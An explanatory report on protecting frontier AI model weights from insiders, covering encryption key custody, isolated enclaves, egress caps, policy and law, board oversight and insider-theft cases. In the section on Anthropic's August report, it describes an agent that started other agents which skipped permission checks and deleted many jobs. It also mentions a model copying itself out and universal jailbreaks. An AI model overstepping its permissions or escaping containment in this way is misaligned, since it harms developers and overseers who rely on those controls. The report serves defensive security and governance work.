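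Requiring signatures from both the builder and the custodian is a 2-of-2 scheme. With the earlier figures of a 10% chance that each party is corrupt and a 10% chance that each is unreachable, both are corrupt only 1% of the time, but at least one is unreachable 19% of the time. That level of unavailability is tolerable for policy changes but would be a nuisance for anything more frequent.

OPAQUE designed the manifest to protect a model's builder from whoever runs the model elsewhere, not from the builder's own insiders. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) quotes Siddique as saying that it "protects the model from the customer". If the suspect is the builder's chief executive, the custodian would have to run the broker outside the company, and the builder's signature would have to require more than the chief executive's consent.

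The manifest is also new. OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI, and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. The downloadable version runs on synthetic evidence in one ordinary program. Its 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but, according to Help Net Security, skip the cryptographic verification of AI processors. Anyone relying on the manifest in a dispute would first have to test it on the machines that serve the model.

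The underlying method is further along. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design in which a broker releases a model's key only after the machine passes an integrity check, called attestation. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, announced in October 2026 that customers could keep their keys outside its cloud and make release conditional on attestation. It described extending NVIDIA's newest protection across processors and the links between them as still planned. A very large model would need that extension because it runs on many chips at once.

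Attestation identifies software but does not show that it is safe. An approved program that contains a function to export the weights will still pass attestation, so someone independent has to read the code first. Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose Model Vault keeps customers' data hidden from Cohere itself, plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak that data. A custodian investigating misuse would want a similar audit, but would need the software to keep logs. Products sold for their privacy may therefore need changes before they can supply evidence in a dispute.

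The people who physically run the hardware still have to be trustworthy. Help Net Security reports that physical attacks on confidential computing chips have been documented, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models of commercial chips exclude them. NVIDIA's design does not cover flaws in the application or attacks that make a service unavailable, so an administrator who can't read a model may still be able to turn it off. A developer that rents its machines at least has another company's staff running them. One that owns its data centre would need outside supervision of the people who can open the racks.

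Requiring someone to approve each new measurement of the code hinders research little for a public service that runs the same program for weeks. It hinders experimental work much more, because a researcher may edit the code many times a day and each edit produces a new measurement.

### Isolated stores for the weights

Another approach is to put the weights, and every system that needs access to them, inside a separate network with very few ways out. RAND recommends modest versions of this, in which developers let only authorised users store or transfer weights over the network and separate the systems that process weights from other systems.

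The SL5 Task Force has the most detailed plan for a strict version. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group brings together AI companies, chip makers, data centre operators and officials. It wants US developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level within three to six months of deciding to. It thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches that level.

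The Task Force's draft standard (Thiergart et al., March 2026) puts a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the weights and the systems that need to read them to train the model, run it, adjust it or study its internal workings.

Software must be on an approved list, pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. Research that can be done using only a model's outputs takes place outside the enclave, in the wider isolated network. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times, and a custodian with the highest internal clearance must take part in approving operations on the weights.

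The plan would stop a lone employee from browsing to the weights and copying them, and it would make tampering harder because new code could not reach the model without review. But much of it depends on the company's own management. The custodians are the developer's staff, and the chief security officer or a site manager certifies the secure areas. Under NIST's guidance on insider threat programmes, which the draft reproduces, the head of the organisation chooses the official in charge. For the plan to work in a dispute over the chief executive, an outsider would have to hold one of the required approvals, and someone outside management would have to certify the secure areas.

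No developer could quickly build what the draft describes. The draft is version 0.1, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, and targets 2028 or 2029. It depends partly on chips that don't yet exist in the form it needs. On NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, for example, memory protection relies on a separate CPU, while Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control it.

This degree of isolation would greatly hamper research. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization typical of government secrecy would reduce productivity prohibitively, and that it was an open question whether a company could keep running models at all at SL5. The draft allows a company to run them internally, but the isolated network cannot serve the public. RAND had assumed that most uses of a frontier model require it to be constantly available online. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind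 a company close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model in-house than from selling access to it.

Training across several sites might become impossible, because each enclave has to sit in one building and enclaves are not allowed to connect directly. Large transfers would travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could, for example, train separately and exchange updates by courier once a day, and they ask for better ideas.

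### How egress limits work

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the enclave in a given time. It works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while most model output is text, which takes up little space. Copying the weights out takes at least their size divided by the cap, so the developer sets the cap low enough that this would take too long for a thief.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every software defence has failed and nobody has noticed the theft. Most other safeguards depend on somebody spotting the suspect in time, which makes the cap unusually helpful in a dispute. If a suspect had started a transfer before the lock, the transfer would still be incomplete when the custodian cut the connection.

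Capping the data that leaves the enclave works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate traffic. Developers can reduce that traffic by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or by sending out totals instead of raw results. Work that produces a lot of data, such as recording a model's internal activity, has to happen inside the enclave. Researchers who mostly read text might barely notice a well-chosen cap, but those who train models across several sites would notice it every day.

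Limiting network traffic is ordinary engineering, but deciding who may change the limit is harder for a company. A chief executive could order staff to raise it on the pretext of a migration, so any increase should require the same approvals as unlocking the model. Taking encrypted disks out of the building should require those approvals too, because a network limit does not prevent it. The limit also does not prevent insiders from misusing the model on the company's own systems, since any limit that allowed people to work would let through a few pages of questions and answers.

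### Proving that a file still exists

Someone who cannot read an encrypted file may still be able to delete it. A suspect might do so to destroy evidence or gain leverage over the company, and a custodian who holds only a share of the key would not notice. Proofs of retention let the custodian check remotely that the file is still there.

When the company archives the file, it divides the file into blocks and publishes a single fingerprint calculated from all of them. The custodian later requests randomly chosen blocks, along with the few intermediate values that connect each block to the fingerprint. The company cannot answer correctly if it has lost or altered those blocks. Because the blocks are encrypted, the custodian learns nothing about the model.

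If 1% of the blocks are missing, a check of 460 random blocks will detect the loss 99% of the time, since 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is about 0.01. This holds however large the file is. More elaborate versions add redundant data so that the company can repair small losses, and they shrink the reply to a short mathematical proof.

Cryptographers developed these methods in the 2000s, and they take almost no resources from research. Storing several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Anthropic, for example, has promised to preserve the weights of its released models, and regular proofs that the files are intact would let outsiders check such a promise. The checks should also cover the decryption key, because an intact file is useless if the people holding shares of the key have lost them.

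A valid proof shows only that the file matches its fingerprint, so a company that registered a file of zeros could produce valid proofs for years. An independent auditor would first have to load the model, confirm that it behaved like the one in use, and watch the company register that file. The proofs also detect deletion but don't prevent it, so a company in a serious dispute might deposit a second encrypted copy with someone who holds no share of the key.

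A proof about one file also cannot rule out readable copies made before the encryption. Encrypting the weights after a dispute begins leaves those copies readable, so a company that wants this protection has to set it up before training saves its first snapshot.

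## Company rules, legal duties and boards

Five leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks, including the theft of a model. None of these frameworks gives an outsider a share of the key to the weights, but they do show which people each company treats as a threat. California and the European Union have made some of the frameworks' commitments legally binding.

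### What developers promise about access

Anthropic publishes the most detail about who can access its weights. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 to end permanent high-level access. Staff would instead get temporary access with as few permissions as possible, after giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. Researchers would use tools that do not expose the weights, and fake weight files would serve as bait for thieves.

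Anthropic reported that by February 2026 a second employee had to approve requests for access to the weights. It also reported that users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour and that network limits slow down large transfers. The company withheld part of its description of the approval rule. Nothing in the public part prevents a chief executive from getting the second approval from a subordinate.

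In a June 2024 account of its research infrastructure, OpenAI described a similar rule that requires several people to approve access to storage holding research weights. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework also limits people and software to the access they need. The framework has no separate rule for executives.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access raw weights alone. The September 2025 version instead refers to RAND's security levels (SL), recommending SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. The insider measures start at SL3, so a model that could help with biological weapons but not with AI research would not trigger them.

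Meta's February 2025 framework restricts access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, aimed in August 2025 to prevent theft by a motivated attacker without state backing.

| Developer and date of the text | Who may reach the weights | Approval by a second person | Insiders and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
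| Anthropic, 2026 | Staff with standing access or an approved request | Yes | Covers only insiders who cannot get access to systems that process weights; mentions the chief executive in advice to the industry |
| OpenAI, 2024–2025 | Staff who need it for their work | Yes, for storage of research weights | No separate rule for executives |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Depends on the RAND level | From SL3 | Insiders from SL3, people with influence over the company from SL4 |
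| Meta, 2025 | A core team or a few experts, for the riskiest models | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI, 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not singled out |

A second approver can stop an employee who is acting alone, but none of these rules requires the approver to be independent of an executive who requests approval.

### How a footnote narrowed Anthropic's promise

In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about ASL-3 in its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 is a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The policy's main text listed "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. Before the change, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Afterwards, it excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and anyone compromised by a state. Eight days after the change,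 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard.

A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore covers the threat from a brilliant hacker in the marketing department without such access, who counts as a basic insider, but not from a junior engineer who may ask for an hour's access. The promise leaves out the people best placed to copy the weights. It also leaves out a chief executive who can request access. A chief executive who can't is formally covered, but may have the power to change the rule on requests.

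Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change in its log of revisions. The main danger at this level was that large numbers of people would get an unfiltered model. That seemed likelier to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its safety training) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, where the number of potential attackers matters a great deal. It is much weaker for an insider who wants a private advantage, because the danger then comes from one person having a model that others lack.

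In November 2025 a post titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* started a dispute over what remained of the promise. Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. But its weights sit on machines owned by cloud providers, so they can be no more secure than those providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have such teams, and a senior executive at one of them could give its team physical access to the machines. The post concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach.

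An Anthropic employee replied that people with authorised access at a cloud provider are also insiders, so the promise did not cover them, and pointed to CISA's broad definition. The critic answered that nearly everyone else took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. The critic estimated that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people on the ordinary reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on the employee's. Both thought a theft of this kind was unlikely. The employee agreed to push for clearer wording.

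The dispute shows that when a company does not promise to stop insiders, defining insiders broadly means the promise covers fewer people. On the employee's reading, the head of a rival company that rents computing power to Anthropic could count as an Anthropic insider.

### What the latest version changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry.

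The latest version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It no longer lists the attackers that each level of security must stop, and Anthropic now describes its protections in periodic risk reports. The February 2026 report kept the old definition of a sophisticated insider but did not settle whether it includes a cloud provider's staff. Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in the August report, according to a security blogger's reading of it, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the August report, Anthropic also said that no frontier developer met the higher standard. It withheld caveats on six of its ten listed security controls and did not identify the six.

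In the July policy, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict the ability of employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around rules on internal use. The recommendation applies once a model could replace a developer's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or once automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's roadmap describes automation on this scale as plausible as soon as early 2027.

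But the clause is in the column for industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot follow unilaterally and unconditionally. It has promised to delay development to satisfy them if it leads with such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It has also promised to match its competitors at that level if they all have strong protections. Neither promise covers a close race with rivals that lack strong protections. Anthropic's commitment to the clause, which is the clearest statement in any of the five frameworks that a chief executive needs restraining, therefore depends partly on what other companies do.

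Anthropic has committed to pursue the monitoring part of the plan regardless. Its safety roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) set a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. The published goal doesn't provide for anyone outside the company to have a copy of the records, or specify who would receive an alert about the chief executive.

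An incident in the August report shows why the target matters. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging or monitoring that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, the deletion alerted the company. Anthropic believed that the agent had made a mistake but had no record to confirm this. An insider who quietly misused a model from an unlogged account would have been even harder to detect.

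### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

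Two of the four dimensions concern custody. Risk treatment includes safeguards against misuse by customers and containment, meaning security measures against the model being stolen or escaping. Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it.

| Company | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 35% | 33% |
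| Meta | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that matches the best commitment any company has made on each criterion. It scores much higher on governance than the real companies, which suggests that they could improve their oversight by adopting commitments others have already made. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

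Readers can't use these numbers to rank companies by how well they guard their weights. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised in their frameworks, and point out that a company may do more than it publishes or fail to keep its promises. They also checked whether a framework described a process, but not whether the process was good. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which came top in both dimensions even though it excluded every insider who could request access to the weights.

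### What the law requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or have started such a training run. Large developers, which are those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, have stricter duties. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a summary for staff at AI companies, a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It must then follow the framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

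"Internal parties" naturally includes a chief executive, but a transfer by the chief executive may not be "unauthorized", since he or she may be the person who authorises transfers. The developer also chooses the measures it describes, and the law may discourage it from making precise promises. A company that promised an outside key holder would be legally bound to have one, whereas it would be hard to show that it had broken a promise of "appropriate controls".

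The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with insiders more directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insider threats, including a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems, and take adequate measures to meet it. The Code's security appendix includes background checks on people who could read or alter unreleased weights, and a register of every device and location that stores them. Such a register would give a custodian the list of copies needed to begin any lockout.

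The rules also differ on when a company has to report an incident.

| Rules | Incident involving weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access that leads to death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including weights leaving the company | 5 days |

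If an executive copied the weights to a private server and nobody was harmed, the company would have to tell the European AI Office but would have no duty to report it as a critical safety incident in California. If the executive misused the model without moving the weights, as in the engineer's case, the specific rules on weights would not apply. The shortest ordinary deadline in the table is 72 hours, which is much longer than it takes to copy a file.

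SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries would give officials some idea of what the internal models can do, but would not identify anyone misusing them unless the company already knew and chose to include it.

Reports also depend on somebody noticing a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights.

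### Protection for the person who reports

The whistleblower rules may matter more than the incident reports for the engineer in the earlier example. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. An executive's suspicious questions about a firm's shares would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk.

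California's general labour law would help the engineer more. As Kodama and Chen explain, it protects every employee in the state who has reasonable cause to report a breach of any state or federal law. That would include insider trading and the company's failure to follow its own published framework. The engineer could therefore go to the authorities without first proving that the model was dangerous.

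A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with any officer or director whom the report accuses. This is one of the few provisions in these laws designed for cases where the suspect is a senior leader. Under the EU Code, companies also promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

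SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code do not require an outside key holder, an approver independent of the chief executive, or a plan for suspending an executive's access. A company could comply with all three while its chief executive kept full control of the weights throughout an investigation. The authorities could punish the company or, under separate European powers, restrict the model, but someone inside the company would still have to cut off the suspect's access on the first day.

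### Who can overrule the head of the company

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers posing similar risks. Staff can report breaches of the policy to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. Reports about the officer's conduct must go to at least one director. The policy has no such rule for the chief executive, although Anthropic widened its reporting channels in a separate document in early 2026.

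The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the plan the company announced in 2023, the trust would gain, in stages, the right to choose a majority of directors. Since April 2026, it has also been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewers. But the trustees do not operate the systems or approve access to weights. To stop a chief executive, they would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to find staff willing to act. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

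In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chaired the committee at the time of the restructuring and did not sit on the corporation's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the committee's first members in May 2024 but left that September.

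Halting a release is a weak remedy for misuse by an executive, because it leaves the model in use inside the company. The committee's wider power to require safety measures might include restricting someone's access, but nobody has publicly tested this. The foundation's power over directors is stronger but slower to use. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so the same people would have had to act in both roles.

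Directors of the other three developers' parent companies are less able to act against a founder. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls a majority at SpaceX, so each could replace directors who tried to remove him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, but neither is its chief executive, so Alphabet's board could dismiss its chief executive or the head of Google DeepMind if the founders supported it.

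### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

Only one frontier developer's board is known to have fired its chief executive. The case shows how far a board can enforce its formal authority when the people who run the systems oppose it, although the dispute wasn't about misuse of a model.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A non-profit controlled the business, and the directors had no duty to maximise returns for investors. Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors. He testified two years later that much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

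On Friday, 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman had made the decision without them. They also removed Brockman from the board, though they wanted him to stay as president. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that day, as did three senior researchers.

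By Saturday, investors were pressing the board to reverse its decision. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that Altman's dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything related to financial, business, safety or security practices. Employees had been told that Altman was dishonest, but not what he had been dishonest about.

On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself wearing a guest badge. The talks failed. Murati had sided with Altman, and late that evening the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

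On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured employees that there were jobs for everyone.

Late on Tuesday, 21 November, less than five days after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement for his return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he accepted an investigation.

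### Who controlled the weights during those days

The directors held legal authority over the company that owned the weights, while Murati and then Shear held executive authority. OpenAI's engineers still ran the systems, and ChatGPT stayed in service. Altman's guest badge suggests that he had lost his normal access to the building, but it isn't evidence of whether he could still access the weights.

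Microsoft physically controlled much of the hardware. OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft sold access to some of them through its own service. Nadella said in an interview that week that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue even if OpenAI disappeared. So OpenAI's board probably could not have gained control of every working copy of the models by giving its own staff an order.

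The public record doesn't show whether Altman could ever reach the weights directly, who could approve access to them, or whether the directors considered freezing that access. No public evidence suggests that anyone made unusual copies, but this is only weak evidence that nobody did, because neither side was accusing the other of taking a model and outsiders had no logs to inspect.

The reversal did not depend on anyone seizing the weights. Nearly all the staff were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer made their threat believable. If they had left, the board could have kept the weights but would have lost the people who train and run the model, and with them most of the company's value. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

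### The argument over board control

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's investigation. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had dismissed him on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or finances.

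This offers defenders of boards some comfort, since it suggests that the directors failed because they prepared poorly. They could have lined up a loyal interim chief executive, warned Microsoft and given staff a fuller explanation. But Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine it if he found out. Consulting more people would have left the board better prepared but made a leak more likely. A board investigating misuse of a model would face the same trade-off, and a suspect who heard of the plan might also copy the weights or destroy evidence.

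Boards also depend on information from the executive they supervise. Toner said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments had to regulate. Taylor and Summers rejected their account of events in the same magazine, citing WilmerHale's findings and OpenAI's new safety committee. Neither argument establishes whether that committee could get reliable information about a chief executive's own use of a model.

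A different criticism is that the board had too much power. Four people with little outside accountability nearly destroyed a company that millions of customers relied on, without hearing from the accused. Better-informed directors might make the same mistake. Judges in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, offer some protection because they can rule on who validly holds office, but they usually rule after the directors have acted.

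Both criticisms apply more strongly to dismissal than to a temporary lockout. Suspending a chief executive's access to the weights for three days, on full pay and with a right to reply, would give staff less reason to revolt and be easy to reverse if the suspicion proved false. It would also give the directors time to check the logs before making a permanent decision. Employees who supported Altman in a vague dispute over candour might have reacted differently to records showing that an executive had misused a model. However, directors might not be able to publish such records without exposing secrets.

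For a lockout to work, someone who can cut off access must already have instructions to obey the board over the chief executive. The company could write that duty into its head of security's contract and bar the chief executive from dismissing that person without the board's consent. The board would also need an outside engineer to confirm that access had ended, since its members could not check this themselves and the company's own staff might be loyal to the suspect.

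## Cases of suspected staff and the orders courts made

A security team can lock out an ordinary employee in minutes without asking the board. In the known cases, the difficulty was either noticing the suspect beforehand or finding copies that had already left the company. The three best-documented suspects at US developers allegedly took documents, code or conversations, so their cases are evidence of how employers and courts treat a suspect, but only indirect evidence about stolen weights.

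### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped its data centres train AI models efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account for almost a year, starting on 21 May 2022. He pasted the contents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 of them. Google logged file transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The charges did not concern model weights. The files covered chip designs, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*.

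During this period a Chinese start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either. Google first noticed a smaller batch of uploads in December 2023. On 8 December Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything but did not mention the earlier files.

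Google left Ding's access in place for another three weeks. Six days after signing, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked him out, searched its records of his network activity and found the year of uploads. The FBI carried out its first search the day before he was due to fly.

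Google could have searched those records on 8 December instead of relying on Ding's signature. Suspending his access until it had done so would have caused very little disruption. Its door records were less reliable, because Ding had a former intern scan his badge so that he appeared to be in the office while he was in China. An egress limit would not have helped, since 500 PDFs are tiny compared with a model.

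At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not legally trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury still took only three hours to convict him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A developer that gives too many people access to its weights could face the same argument.

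In August 2026 the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* also reports restitution of over $189,000 and a $25,000 fine, although Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

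### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Google confronted its suspect early but left him with access, whereas OpenAI appears to have kept its suspicions quiet until the police were ready. Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

Prosecutors allege that on 28 September 2026 Alfozan plugged a small audio recorder into a television in an executive conference room. They say he had encrypted its memory card and used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build such a device. OpenAI found the recorder two days later. Security footage appeared to show Alfozan looking behind the television, according to *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (Khaleej Times, 2026). *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its own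 models to understand the device and identify who had planted it. OpenAI then referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him the same day and said that nobody had taken weights, source code or customer data.

Nine days passed between the discovery and the arrest, and press reports do not say whether OpenAI reduced Alfozan's access in that time. Disabling his account would have warned him. Prosecutors asked the court to seal the case because they feared he would flee, and he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Waiting is easier to justify when a suspect is recording meetings than when the suspect can copy a model. If the suspect can copy a model, the company could quietly remove their permission to read weights while leaving their email and ordinary tools working.

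More evidence has emerged since Alfozan's arrest, but no charges have been added. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family* describes messages urging him to join a Saudi AI initiative. In November prosecutors said they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and that he allegedly photographed the terms of a deal with another company. His lawyers portray him as an overcurious tinkerer. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) reports that they also stress that the only charge is under a law against secret recording. The maximum sentence is five years.

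A magistrate judge refused bail on 19 October because Alfozan might flee. A month later prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November they told the same judge that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material without having stolen it, so both statements can be true. The judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

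An employer has to decide on access before prosecutors settle such questions. OpenAI had good reason to keep Alfozan off its systems in October even if nobody ever proves that he was a spy. Withdrawing access requires much weaker evidence than a conviction does, provided the company can restore it later.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li was an engineer at xAI who planned to join OpenAI. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files on 25 July 2025, shortly before he left, and one press report says he was accused of taking its "entire code base". PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* describes xAI's claim that he renamed and compressed files and deleted his browser history and system logs. A routine security review revealed the copying on 11 August.

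On 14 and 15 August Li met xAI's lawyers, with his own criminal defence lawyer present. According to xAI, he admitted the theft in a handwritten note. On 18 August he handed over devices and authorised the company to search them. But xAI says he had changed the password to an important account on 11 August, which defeated the purpose of the agreement. It also says it later found accounts he had not disclosed. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* sets out these allegations, which no court has tested at trial.

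So even with a confession and a signed authorisation, xAI could not tell how many copies existed. On 28 August it sued in federal court in San Francisco. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) named Li as the only defendant and accused him, among other things, of breaking his confidentiality agreement. On 2 September, 39 days after the alleged copying, Judge Rita Lin issued a restraining order, an emergency order that applies until a fuller hearing.

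### What the order required

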